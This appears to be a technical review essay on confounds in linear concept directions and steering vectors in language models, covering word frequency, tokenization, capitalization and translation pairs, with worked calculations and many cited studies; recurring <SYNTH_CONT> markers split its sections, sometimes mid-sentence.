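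The approximation works well in practice. Cho and colleagues ran 8,192 passages through each model, averaged the probability of every token, and used linear regression to predict the logarithm of that average from the token's unembedding vector. The regression explained 89% of the variation in GPT-2, 86% in Pythia-2.8B and 88% in GPT-J, but none of the variation in random numbers. Only a few of the top principal components correlated strongly with probability. This supports the earlier guess that frequency is a high-variance confound.

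Cho and colleagues also tested whether the direction has a causal role by editing the vectors of randomly chosen tokens along it. They aimed to make a token up to 20 times more or less probable. On average, the edits missed the target by a factor of 1.2 in GPT-2 and 1.4 in GPT-J. Edits in GPT-2 XL were less precise, missing by a factor of 1.9, but this was still better than making no edit, which missed by a factor of 3. Estimating the direction from only two passages was enough for fairly precise edits in GPT-2.

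*Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) looks for the same information in three newer models, Qwen-2.5, Mistral and Llama-3.1. It starts from word frequencies in public text and works backward to the internal state that would produce those frequencies as predictions. It then uses this state to identify which directions of the unembedding matrix affect common tokens most.

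Models also rely on word frequency more in some texts than in others. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) identified neurons, most clearly in Pythia-410M, that raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. This moves the model's predictions toward or away from overall word frequencies, which are a sensible default when the model is uncertain. A concept direction that contains frequency may therefore also respond to the model's uncertainty. For instance, a male/female detector might give a more "male" reading for a text that mentions nobody, only because the next word is hard to guess.

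### The length of a token's vector

Several studies from 2026 relate a token's frequency to the length of its vector instead of its direction, and they disagree about the relationship. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found that early in OLMo-1B's training, unembedding vectors were longer for more frequent tokens up to about 10,000 occurrences, and shorter beyond that. *Measuring Affinity* reports that less probable tokens tend to have longer unembedding vectors. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) likewise starts from earlier findings that frequent tokens have shorter vectors than rare ones. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) finds that the most frequent tokens lose length in their input vectors, but it reports a correlation of only 0.03 between frequency and output vector length.

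Some of the disagreement probably arises because studies measure different vectors. In a model with separate input and output vectors, Lopardo and colleagues found that the input vectors had barely moved from their starting lengths after 20 billion tokens of training, while the output vectors had changed a lot. A relationship that rises and then falls can also look positive, negative or absent, depending on which tokens a study includes.

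Vector length can still contaminate a concept direction. Suppose the second word of every pair is rarer, and its vector is 5% longer only because of that. Each difference vector then contains an extra 5% of the second word's vector, so the mean difference contains an extra 5% of the average second-word vector. In a male/female list, that average represents whatever the female words have in common, including that they refer to people. Rescaling every word vector to length one before subtracting would prevent this, but it would not remove the effect of frequency on the vectors' directions.

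### Why a small frequency component matters for steering

A steering vector v changes the score of every token y in the vocabulary in proportion to v·γ(y). If v contains a frequency component, it raises the scores of rare tokens and lowers those of common ones, or the reverse, regardless of gender. This effect can be large even when frequency is a very small part of the direction, because frequency varies much more across the vocabulary than between the two words in a gender pair.

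Suppose each token's vector contains a fixed vector r multiplied by the logarithm of the token's rarity, and r is at right angles to the gender vector. In the Wikipedia list, the average pair differs in frequency by a factor of 1.5, or 0.39 in natural logarithms, so the mean difference vector contains 0.39r. Two tokens whose frequencies differ by a factor of 1,000 are 6.9 apart on the same scale. When we steer along the mean difference vector, its frequency component changes the relative score of these two tokens about 18 times (6.9/0.39) as much as that of the average gender pair.

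Suppose steering makes the female word of an average pair 100 times more likely relative to the male word, which changes their relative score by 4.6. If frequency accounts for only 2% of that change, or 0.09, then the rarer of the two unrelated tokens gains 18 × 0.09, or 1.6. That makes it about five times more likely relative to the common one, although neither has anything to do with gender. If frequency accounts for 5%, the factor is nearly 60. Steering toward male would instead favor common tokens.

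A test that looks only at "queen" and "king" would miss this. Text-generation experiments by Kobayashi and colleagues suggest how it would affect longer outputs, since deleting the bias b shifts probability from common to rare words in much the same way. Deleting the bias raised GPT-2 small's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts human writing, from 19.4 to 65.9. Without the bias, the models, especially the small ones, tended to produce more proper nouns, repetition and ungrammatical sentences.

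Milder changes were harder to notice. In GPT-2 large, halving the bias made the text more varied and slightly raised a measure of its similarity to human writing. Someone who steered a model toward "female" and got a more varied vocabulary might mistakenly attribute this to how the model represents women.

### Overlap with the frequent/infrequent direction

Park and colleagues estimated a frequent/infrequent direction from 32 pairs of synonyms, which allows a direct check for frequency in the other 26 concepts. If a male/female direction contains no frequency, its inner product with the frequent/infrequent direction should be close to zero. The frequent/infrequent direction has a high overlap with many unrelated concepts under the Euclidean inner product and a much smaller one under the causal inner product. Park and colleagues show these values only as colors in a heatmap.

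Short lists make the overlap look smaller than it is, because random differences between pairs add length to both estimates. In the earlier worked example, the confound was 0.4 times as long as the concept. Suppose this confound is frequency and the synonym pairs are as noisy as the gender pairs. With 11 gender pairs and 32 synonym pairs, the expected inner product would be about 0.25, compared with 0.37 for unlimited pairs. The overlap should still be detectable, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.016.

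High Euclidean values are thus good evidence that something in the synonym list also affects many other concepts. Frequency is the most likely candidate, though intensity is another. The heatmap also shows only absolute values, so we can't tell from it whether male/female points toward rarer tokens, as we would expect from the Wikipedia counts, or toward more common ones.

*Concepts Whisper* (2026) provides indirect evidence from four newer models, including Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. It builds concept directions from pairs of single tokens and measures how far they concentrate in the high-variance directions of the unembedding vectors. On a scale where positive values mean concentration, concept pairs averaged about +0.07 and random pairs about −0.10. The paper attributes this to models placing concepts where they most influence token scores. A systematic frequency difference within the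 concept pairs would also produce some concentration, since token probability lies mainly along the top principal components. But random pairs usually differ more in frequency than concept pairs do, and their vector differences did not concentrate, which counts against frequency as the main cause.

Park and colleagues' steering results are somewhat reassuring about the causal inner product. They added increasing amounts of a male/female steering vector based on that inner product after the words "Long live the". At the highest strength, the five most probable tokens were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women". These are all common words, and a strong push toward rare tokens might have produced obscure ones. But looking at the top five is a weak test, because a rare token can become many times more probable and still not appear there. A better test would compare the change in score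 with log frequency across all tokens that have no gender, for both the causal steering vector and the plain mean.

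## Tokenization and the single-token restriction

Park and colleagues used only words that are single tokens in LLaMA-2, because a word split into several tokens has no single unembedding vector. Tokenizers keep common words whole and break up rare ones, so this restriction biases the selection of pairs toward common words. A single token can also represent more than the listed word. In LLaMA-2, the token for French "est" is also the beginning of English "estuary".

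### How a tokenizer builds its vocabulary

Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024), in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*, describe a token vocabulary as a compromise between short strings, which can combine into any text, and long strings, which are more efficient. The most widely used way of finding one is byte-pair encoding:

1. Start with single characters as the vocabulary.
2. Count how often each pair of neighboring units occurs in a large body of text.
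3. Merge the most frequent pair into a new unit, such as "t" and "h" into "th".
4. Repeat until the vocabulary has the planned size.

Tokenization keeps frequent words intact and splits rare ones into pieces, as Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) note in *From Tokens to Words*. It splits words without regard to meaning. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which LLaMA-2 splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern".

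LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so Park and colleagues had to leave it out. The split does not follow the suffix -ess, presumably because "cess" is also common in words like "process" and "success". To produce "princess", the model has to choose "prin" and then, with "prin" added to the text, choose "cess". If "prince" is a single token, the comparison between the two words is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{princess}\mid x)}{P(\text{prince}\mid x)} = \lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{prin})-\gamma(\text{prince})\big) + \log P(\text{cess}\mid x,\text{prin})$$

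The first term has the familiar form, but its difference vector is between "prince" and the fragment "prin". The second term depends on a new text vector that the model computes after "prin". No fixed vector can replace both terms for every text, so the definition of a concept direction does not apply to this pair.

### Words that are also pieces of other words

A word that is a single token can also be a piece of longer words, and leaving out words that the tokenizer splits does not fix this. Park and colleagues give the French examples "bas" (down) and "est" (east), which also begin "basalt", "basil", "estuary" and "estrogen". They write that they cannot handle this problem and that "it gives a lot of noise to our results".

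The model has only one vector for the token "est", so that vector has to give the token a high score wherever it is likely to appear. This includes English texts about rivers, where "est" can be the start of "estuary", and French texts where it means "is", which is far more common than its meaning "east". The difference vector of east/est therefore contains much besides the change of language.

A vocabulary built mostly from English text probably contains some French words only because they are also pieces of English ones. If so, word fragments are more common on the French side of the list, and averaging will keep that difference. Averaging would shrink the effect of idiosyncratic confounds, such as the particular words that "est" can begin, and "noise" would then describe only those.

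Word fragments also make steering results harder to interpret. Park and colleagues steered LLaMA-2 toward "female" after the words "The prince matured and eventually became the". At a medium strength, the two most probable tokens were "em" and "r", which they identify as the beginnings of words such as "emperor" and "ruler". But "em" can also begin "empress", so the token alone doesn't show whether the full word would be male or female. At the highest strength, "queen" was the most probable token and "em" was still fifth.

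### Which pairs remain

BATS has 50 pairs for each relation, so the length of Park and colleagues' lists shows roughly how many pairs the single-token rule removes.

| Relation | Example | Pairs left out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| verb/past tense | accept/accepted | 47 |
| verb/third person | accept/accepts | 32 |
| adjective/comparative | bad/worse | 19 |
| verb/verb + er | begin/beginner | 14 |
| male/female | actor/actress | 11 |
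| adjective/superlative | bad/worst | 9 |
| verb/verb + able | accept/acceptable | 6 |
| adjective/un + adjective | able/unable | 5 |

Other choices may have removed some pairs, but the single-token rule probably removed most of them. Liu and colleagues, whose method also accepts words split into several tokens, have much longer lists for un- and male/female. The rule removes few past tenses but nearly all words with un- or -able, which are longer and usually rarer than the words they come from. So the relations that lose the most pairs lose them mainly because of words on one side of the pair.

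In *Different Tokenization Schemes Lead to Comparable Performance in Spanish Number Agreement*, Arnett, Rivière and colleagues (2024) measured how the tokenization of Spanish plurals relates to their frequency. They used the vocabulary of BETO, an older Spanish model with 110 million parameters, and looked up 2,071 plural nouns in a record of more than three million spoken words. Single-token plurals had a log frequency 0.59 higher than plurals that the tokenizer splits at the ending, such as naranja + s. That is a factor of 1.8 if the logarithms are natural and 3.9 if they are base 10. Plurals split elsewhere, such as neuro + nas, had a log frequency another 0.18 lower. Whether and where the tokenizer split a plural explained a third of the variation in log frequency.

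In gender pairs, tokenizers more often split the female word. For *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*, Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023) asked native speakers to translate 40 professions into German, Spanish and Hebrew, producing 45 to 67 pairs per language, such as Arzt/Ärztin. The tokenizers of two translation systems split the feminine forms into more tokens than the masculine ones, and kept only a small share of the feminine forms as single tokens. The gap was smaller in Spanish, where the feminine often replaces an ending instead of adding one, as in consejero/consejera. Eluz and colleagues think the feminine forms split more because they are rarer in the training text.

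The rule removes a pair if either word is split, so it favors pairs whose female word is unusually common. This changes the frequency confound as well as the length of the list. Suppose a word needs a certain count to get its own token, and the number of male words above any count is inversely proportional to that count, as is roughly true of words in general. A pair whose female word is a quarter as common as its male word then survives a quarter as often as a pair with equal frequencies. If half the full list is of each kind, 80% of the surviving pairs have equal frequencies, and the geometric mean of the frequency ratio falls from 2 to about 1.3.

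The single-token rule can therefore make a direction less confounded by word frequency, and probably by the suffix -ess, since it removes words like "princess". But he/she passes the rule despite its large difference in frequency, because both words are far above any frequency threshold. The leave-one-out test uses only words that passed the rule, so a good result does not show that the direction fits rarer pairs. Comparing suffixed with unsuffixed gender pairs also becomes difficult if most suffixed words have no vector.

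### Leading spaces and capital letters

A common word usually has more than one token. Most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so "to" at the start of a text and " to" in the middle have separate tokens and separate vectors. Land and Meister (2026), in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, count up to six forms of a word, which can be lower case, capitalized or all capitals, each with or without the space. OpenAI's cl100k vocabulary of 2022 stores 3,784 of the 10,000 most frequent English words as single tokens, in an average of 4.2 forms each.

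These forms are not interchangeable. In *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2-style models in which every token had an artificial duplicate, used at random in its place. The input vectors of a token and its duplicate had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. For real variants, such as now/Now or the same string with and without a space, the average was only about 0.4.

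A word's token with a leading space occurs in different contexts from its token without one. With the space, "he" is the pronoun, but without it, "he" is often a piece of a longer word, such as "breathe" or, in LLaMA-2's tokenization, "northeastern". A researcher who looks up "he" without the space for the pair he/she may therefore get a token that is mostly used as a word fragment.

Variants of a word seem to differ in a partly regular way. When Schäfer and colleagues gave each word and its capitalized form the same input vector, the model's predictions became worse. Adding one learned vector to every capitalized word brought them back to about the original level. The same method worked for spaces and for plurals, but it did not fully restore the predictions when all three kinds of variant were merged at once. A shared vector helps in estimating a lower/upper case direction, but it can also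 systematically confound any other list that mixes forms.

Land and Meister found 5,178 words that are a single token in cl100k only with a leading space or only without one. A program that accepts any single-token form of a word could therefore accidentally pair " actor", with the space, with "actress", without it. If this happens mostly to the rarer words, the average will include a difference in spacing. Requiring the same form on both sides prevents this but shortens the list.

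### Averaging the pieces

The single-token restriction excludes most words. Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, report that for most models, single tokens make up less than 1% of the entries in a multilingual word database, although the database also includes compounds and expressions. Nguyen and Leng add that some concepts have no suitable word. For example, the untruth of "The earth is flat" does not come from any single token.

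The simplest way to include split words is to average the vectors of their pieces. *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs* (2025) combined pieces to apply Park and colleagues' method to the part-whole relation, arguing that a concept's direction should not depend on whether its words are single tokens.

Averaging the unembedding vectors of a word's tokens loses their order. Valois and colleagues point out that Gemma 2 splits English "admit" into "ad" and "mit", and Spanish "mitad" (half) into "mit" and "ad". Both words have the same average, so their difference vector is zero. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) makes the same objection with "black hole" and "hole black".

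Averaging also shortens vectors. The average of two perpendicular vectors of length one has length 0.71, and the average of three mutually perpendicular ones has length 0.58. If the female word is split into pieces and the male word is whole in most pairs, the mean difference will include the contrast between split and whole words, which has nothing to do with sex. Comparing only words with the same number of pieces reduces the problem.

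Researchers can instead average the model's internal states across a word's pieces. These states depend on the preceding text, so they retain some information about order. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared this with using only the first or last piece and found the average most consistent. There is still no standard choice. *PoolBench* (2026) tests 19 ways of combining internal states for probes and steering vectors.

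### The last piece's internal state

When a word is split into several tokens, a language model combines information about the earlier tokens at the position of the last one, so the state there can represent the whole word. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by inserting the state into a prompt for LLaMA-2-7B to repeat a word twice. With states from the best layers, the model reproduced the correct word 64% of the time, even though it had never received such vectors as input. For 22.6% of split words, no layer's state produced the correct word.

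In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) artificially split single-token words and compared the state at the last piece with the state for the intact word. Their similarity depended heavily on the split. In LLaMA-2-7B, the cosine was 0.91 for "poor" split as po + or, but 0.48 for "error" split as err + or. The split and intact versions led to the same most likely next token 78% of the time among the fifth of words with the highest cosines, compared with 24% among the lowest fifth.

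Splitting a word at a grammatical boundary is not always better. When "advanced" was split as ad + vanced, the model handled it well and produced continuations such as "technology". When it was split as advance + d, the continuations included "raft" and "iet", as if the final "d" had started a new word such as "draft" or "diet". A list that pairs verbs with their past tenses could therefore contain many past-tense forms that the model processes incorrectly.

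This problem can shift a model's states in a consistent direction. Busigin and Pinter subtracted the average state of badly reconstructed words from that of well reconstructed ones, much as one would to compute a concept direction. In an early layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the resulting vector ranked a well reconstructed word above a badly reconstructed one 94% of the time. The test was easier because it used only the best and worst reconstructed fifths of the words. Still, if the second words in a list of pairs are reconstructed worse than the first, the average difference between them will include this vector.

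The experiment covers only words that have a single-token form, because the comparison requires one. Busigin and Pinter say the results may not carry over to rare words and names, which the single-token rule excludes.

### Representing a word by several vectors

Valois and colleagues avoid reducing a split word to one vector. In their Frame Representation Hypothesis, a word is an ordered list of the unembedding vectors of its pieces, called a frame. To compare a word A of k pieces with a word B of m pieces, they match the pieces by position. With every vector rescaled to length one under the causal inner product, the similarity is

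$$\rho(A,B)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{km}}\sum_{j=1}^{\min(k,m)}\langle a_j,b_j\rangle_C$$

This solves the problem of "admit" and "mitad", because the formula compares "ad" with "mit" and then "mit" with "ad". But the formula works less well when only one word is split. For prince/princess, it compares "prince" with "prin" and ignores "cess". Even if the vectors for "prince" and "prin" were identical, the similarity would be only 1/√2, or 0.71.

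Valois and colleagues represent a concept as the frame closest to a set of words that share it, filling the missing positions of short words with zeros. The third vector of the frame comes only from words with at least three tokens, which tend to be rare. They then subtract one concept's frame from another's, such as man from woman, and find the frame nearest to the result. Their word sets are groups of synonyms in many languages rather than matched pairs, so the two sets may differ in frequency, language or number of tokens.

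Their main evidence is that the pieces of over 99% of words are linearly independent (no piece's vector is a weighted sum of the others). This is a weak test, since a few vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost always independent. They also found that words project positively onto their own concept's frame, while random frames do not. But each frame was fitted to the same words, so some of this agreement is automatic. A fairer test would leave each word out of the fit in turn, as Park and colleagues did with pairs.

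### Comparing directions across tokenizations

Some evidence suggests that a direction estimated from whole words also applies to split ones. Arnett and colleagues averaged BETO's internal states over each noun's pieces and found the axis that best separates single-token singulars from single-token plurals. Split plurals, including artificially split ones, fell in the same range on this axis as whole plurals. Other axes could separate the kinds of plural, so the states also contained information about tokenization. These results cover only grammatical number. Inflections have the most consistent directions, so a male/female direction may not apply to split words as well.

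*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) ranks the vocabularies of small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, which use different tokenizers, by how well each token aligns with a direction for uncertainty. The top tokens were the same in all three models, with words like "Unfortunately" and "Sorry" at one end and "Paris" and "Tokyo" at the other. In Qwen, the Chinese words for the two cities also appeared. The paper concludes that the direction is not an artifact of the tokenizer. The comparison does seem to rule out an effect of the particular way each tokenizer splits words, but it cannot rule out an effect of keeping common words whole, because all three tokenizers do that.

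A more controlled comparison could use the 298-million-parameter models that Land and Meister trained on the same text with different tokenizers. Some of these tokenizers use one token for a word whether or not a space precedes it. Models with those tokenizers predicted text slightly better than the standard version in English and Russian, with no significant difference in Korean. Estimating a male/female direction in each English model, with the same word pairs, would show how much the direction depends on the tokenizer.

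## Translation pairs and language differences

An English-to-French direction should represent only a change of language, but "avril" also lacks the capital letter of "April" and is probably much rarer in LLaMA-2's training text, about 90% of which is English. Some such differences are confounds, while others are arguably part of being French. It is hard to tell which are which because there is no agreed definition of what counts as part of a language.

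### What changes along with the language

| What changes | Example | Can it change while the language stays the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Overall frequency | house/maison | Yes, both languages have common and rare words |
| Capitalization | April/avril | Yes, "Avril" can begin a sentence |
| Accents | already/déjà | Barely, though French writers often omit them on capitals |
| Grammatical gender of nouns | house/maison (feminine) | No, every French noun has a gender |
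| Script, for other language pairs | English "house", Russian "дом" | Sometimes, since people write Serbian in two scripts |

Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values exists, a criterion that helps to sort this list. Language and capitalization are separable, because "always", "Always", "toujours" and "Toujours" are all words. Capitalization is therefore a concept of its own, and a confound when it changes together with the language. Language and grammatical gender are not separable, because English has no masculine or feminine version of "house" to pair with "maison". No choice of nouns could hold gender fixed, so by this criterion it is part of the difference between English and French.

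In a broader sense, "French" can also mean everything that makes a text look French to a reader. Accents and capitalization rules are then part of the concept, and someone who steers a model toward French would want it to write "avril" rather than "Avril" in the middle of a sentence.

Frequency is harder to place. Suppose French makes up 1% of the training text. A word as common within French as its translation is within English then occurs 90 times less often overall. If each word occurs in only one language, the log ratio splits into two terms:

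$$\log\frac{P(\text{maison})}{P(\text{house})} = \log\frac{P(\text{French})}{P(\text{English})} + \log\frac{P(\text{maison}\mid\text{French})}{P(\text{house}\mid\text{English})}$$

The term for the two languages is the same for every pair, so averaging over pairs doesn't remove it. In this example it is −4.5, more than 11 times the size of the average gap in the Wikipedia gender pairs (0.39). The term for the two words varies from pair to pair. It might average out in a fair sample, but the single-token rule probably makes it positive on average and so offsets part of the language term, because a French word must be very common within French to get its own token in a mostly English vocabulary.

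On the narrow reading, the constant term is clearly a confound. Its sign would reverse in a model trained mostly on French, even though "maison" would be just as French. On the broad reading, the constant term is the model's estimate of how likely French is before it has seen any text, which a French detector could reasonably use. The broad reading is less convincing for steering, because a rarity component also raises the scores of German words and obscure English words.

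Noun gender can also leave a trace that has little to do with language. Let m and f be the vectors that masculine and feminine gender add to a French noun. If 60% of the nouns in a list are masculine, the mean difference contains

$$0.6\,m + 0.4\,f = \tfrac{1}{2}(m+f) + 0.1\,(m-f)$$

The (m + f)/2 part represents having a gender at all, which is a property of French nouns. The rest comes from an imbalance between masculine and feminine nouns in the list. If the model represents grammatical gender partly in the same way as sex, this imbalance will make the English/French direction overlap slightly with the male/female direction.

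### Word lists and Wikipedia texts

Park and colleagues used two sources of translations and estimated the directions from the ChatGPT-4 lists, which have 35 pairs each for French/German and French/Spanish but only 22 for German/Spanish. Their examples are April/avril, ami/Freund, année/año and Arbeit/trabajo. All but année/año change capitalization as well as language. Ami/Freund also changes the meaning slightly, since "Freund" can mean "boyfriend".

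To test the directions on real text, they took pairs from word2word, a public bilingual dictionary. They kept a pair only if each word was the other's top translation and both were single tokens, as in house/maison and musique/música. They then collected Wikipedia passages of random length, each ending just before one of these words. The French/Spanish set had 218 French and 214 Spanish passages.

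As predicted, French passages had mostly negative values along the French/Spanish direction and Spanish passages had mostly positive ones. The male/female direction did not separate the two groups. This is stronger evidence than the leave-one-out test because it comes from ordinary text, while the leave-one-out test used only pairs from the direction's own list.

French/Spanish is also the easiest case to interpret, because the two languages have similar capitalization rules and grammatical gender, and both are small parts of the training data. English/French is harder to interpret, because a direction that represented only token rarity might pass the same test. French tokens are rare overall, and the model gives them high scores after a French passage, so that passage's vector would have a larger inner product with a rarity vector than an English passage's would.

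Marinov and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B and found that their Italian/Portuguese direction partly separated French passages from Spanish ones. They attribute this to similarities between related languages. Portuguese and Spanish share many spellings that Italian and French lack, so the direction may partly represent those spellings.

The word pairs came from word2word for English, German, French and Spanish, and from Google Translate for Dutch, Swedish, Portuguese and Italian. The weak Dutch/Swedish result may therefore reflect translation quality as well as the closeness of the languages.

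Both experiments showed an overlap between capitalization and German. If Park and colleagues are right that this is because the languages have different capitalization rules, the lower/upper direction should have a positive inner product with French/German, since going from French to German capitalizes the nouns. The inner product should be negative with German/Spanish, where the nouns lose their capitals, and slightly negative with English/French, because French doesn't capitalize words like "April". The published heatmaps show only absolute values, but anyone with the code could check the signs in a few minutes.

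### The triangle check

If language directions behave like steps on a map, going from French to German and then from German to Spanish should lead to the same place as going straight from French to Spanish. For a single word in three languages, this is always true:

$$(\text{Freund}-\text{ami}) + (\text{amigo}-\text{Freund}) = \text{amigo}-\text{ami}$$

The German vector cancels, whatever it contains. It also cancels in the means if all three lists use the same word triples. Rescaling each mean to length one would break the equality, so the check has to use the means at their original lengths.

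A confound tied to a language therefore can't make the check fail. Suppose a capital letter adds a vector k to every German word. The French/German mean contains k and the German/Spanish mean contains −k, so they cancel in the sum. The check still holds exactly, although two of the three directions are contaminated. Rarity cancels in the same way, as does anything else the German words share.

The check can fail only if the lists use different words. If 80% of the German words in one list are capitalized nouns but only 50% in the other, the sum contains an extra 0.3k. This failure would show that the two sets of German words differ, but not that German has a capitalization confound, which exists whether or not the check fails.

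Separate lists also fail through chance alone. In the earlier worked example, each difference vector had a concept part of length 1 and a random remainder of length 3. For independent lists of 35, 22 and 35 pairs, the expected squared length of the discrepancy is

$$9\left(\tfrac{1}{35}+\tfrac{1}{22}+\tfrac{1}{35}\right) \approx 0.92$$

The typical error is 0.96, nearly the length of the concept vector. The lists in the LLaMA-2 experiment probably contain different words, if only because a French word can have a single-token translation in German but not in Spanish. A failed check would mean little unless it were compared with results from random splits of one list.

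The same cancellation explains some results that seem to reveal something about languages. If the average vectors of English, French, German and Spanish words (E, F, G and S) are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between F − E and G − F is −0.5, because both contain F, while the cosine between F − E and S − G is zero. Park and colleagues found this pattern under the causal inner product. English/French overlapped strongly with French/German and French/Spanish, but was nearly orthogonal to German/Spanish.

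Under the Euclidean inner product, however, English/French had little overlap with any of the other three directions, probably because French, German and Spanish share a large component that English lacks. If this component has length 3, the cosine between F − E and G − F shrinks from −0.5 to −0.21, because the component is in F − E but not in G − F. Token rarity is a good candidate for the component, since whitening shrinks high-variance components and token probability lies mostly along the top few. Grammatical gender would also fit, since all three languages have it. In either case, the Euclidean English/French direction seems to mostly capture how English differs from all three languages.

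Marinov and colleagues report that the languages in a family form a simplex, which is a triangle for three languages and a tetrahedron for four. This is weak evidence of structure, because any three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and any four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane. More closely related languages also lie nearer to one another, which is more interesting, although shared spelling could cause this too.

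### Separating language from meaning

People use Serbian's Latin and Cyrillic alphabets interchangeably and can convert one into the other letter by letter, so it is possible to change the script of a Serbian text and nothing else. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) compared 30 Serbian sentences in both alphabets in five Gemma 3 models by measuring the overlap in active features. These features are extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal state into many separate components. An overlap of 1 means two sentences activate the same features.

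| Sentences compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Same sentence, Latin and Cyrillic | 0.58 |
| Sentence and its paraphrase, same script | 0.54 |
| Unrelated sentences, Latin and Cyrillic | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentences, Serbian and English | 0.19 |

Changing the alphabet of a Serbian sentence altered the features slightly less than rewording it did, even though the versions in the two alphabets have different tokens. The feature overlap between these versions grew from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest. The test used only thirty sentences, and Serbian is an unusually favorable case, but the result suggests that script need not be a large part of how a model represents meaning.

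Script still has a separate direction. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) took 900 sentences in Hindi and Arabic, each written in both its native script and Latin letters, and subtracted the model's average internal state for one script from its average for the other. Adding this vector usually switched the script of the model's answers while largely preserving their meaning. A vector made from Hindi and Arabic also turned Cyrillic, Greek and Thai output into Latin letters. Steering in the opposite direction sometimes moved Polish output toward Cyrillic and French output toward Arabic script.

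This gives anyone who builds an English/Hindi direction from ordinary translations an estimate of the part that is due to script. The estimate may also include some informality, because romanized Hindi presumably occurs mostly in messages and online comments. Serbian would be a better source for this reason.

Studies disagree about which layers of a model represent language:

- Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained probes to recognize five languages in six models. Average accuracy was near chance on the input vectors, but between 93% and almost 100% after the first layer.
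- Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, trained classifiers on about 200 languages in Llama 3.2 1B. The average F-score was 0.91 in the first layer and never fell below 0.88.
- *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a test of methods for changing a model's output language, places language information mainly in layers 16 to 32 of Llama-3.1-8B, where the average vectors of different languages are furthest apart.

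These results are compatible if language is recognizable in every layer but makes up a larger share of the vector in later ones. A probe needs only a small, consistent difference, whereas the cosine between two average vectors depends on how large that difference is relative to the rest of the vectors. The sudden jump in Kim and Lee's results may also be an artifact of using the vector of each sentence's final token. That token is often a period, whose input vector contains little information about the language. By the next layer, its vector can include information from the other words.

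Martins and Dunn go further and argue that language organizes the model's representations more than content does. They found that 98% to 99% of Spanish, Portuguese and French sentences from the European Parliament were closest to the average vector of their own language. Averaging removes the content of individual sentences, so this comparison only tests languages against each other. A sentence could be much more similar to its own translation than to a random sentence in the same language and still be closest to its own language's average. The result shows that language is easy to recognize in all layers, but not that it shapes the representations more than content does.

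### Unequal training data and shared spelling

The amount of training data affects how well a language direction works. *CLaS-Bench* built its vectors from the average internal states for 10 million tokens of text in each of 32 languages. It scored the steered answers on whether they were in the right language and relevant to the question. Llama-3.1-8B scored 96 out of 100 for French but only 33 for Georgian and 16 for Maltese. When the model was asked to answer in the language instead of being steered, it scored 80 for Georgian and 69 for Maltese. The model can therefore write these languages to some extent, but the difference of averages doesn't capture how it does so.

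Kim and Lee report another effect of the training data. For each language, they found the vocabulary tokens that best matched the probe's direction and counted how many belonged to that language. For Chinese, the share was 16.4% in models with substantial Chinese training data and 3.9% in models trained mostly on English. For Spanish, French and German, it was 2% or less in every model. They conclude that models do not distinguish languages by surface features such as script.

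The numbers are weak evidence for this conclusion. The counting rule identified French, Spanish and German tokens by their accented and other special letters, so "maison" and "avril" presumably did not count as French. Models with more Chinese training data also tend to have more Chinese tokens in their vocabularies, which would raise the Chinese share even for a random direction. Comparing each share with that language's share of the whole vocabulary would correct for this.

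An artificial experiment isolates the effect of language imbalance much better. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2-style models on two copies of English that had identical grammar and meanings but separate tokens. The average cosine similarity between the vectors of equivalent tokens was 0.02 when each copy made up half of the training data and 0.28 when the split was 90/10.

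Every token and its copy form a perfect counterfactual pair, since only the "language" differs. Yet with equal shares, the model gave the two nearly unrelated vectors. Subtracting one from the other therefore does not cancel the word's meaning, and the difference vector keeps a large component specific to that pair. Even exact pairs do not guarantee parallel difference vectors if the model has not learned that the two words correspond.

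The result also implies that equal training data would remove the systematic difference in frequency between two languages but could make their word vectors correspond less well. It is unclear whether this holds for real languages. When Schäfer and colleagues tested English and French, the rarer language still benefited from the more common one, but they could not establish that the imbalance was the cause.

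Real languages also share scripts and spellings. In Martins and Dunn's test, Thai had an F-score of at least 0.99 in every layer, and no other language in the data uses the Thai script. Hindi's F-score never rose above 0.77, and the classifier confused it with other languages that use the Devanagari script. A direction for Thai could therefore mostly represent its script and still score almost perfectly on this test.

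They also tested 70 strings that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana", and concluded that the model leans toward Spanish, but their counts don't clearly support this. In layer 8, 77% of these strings were closest to the Portuguese average. In layer 16, 68% were closest to the French average, as were 97% of the strings that were clearly Portuguese. Something other than language must have affected the distances in that layer, perhaps the difference between short news sentences and parliamentary speeches.

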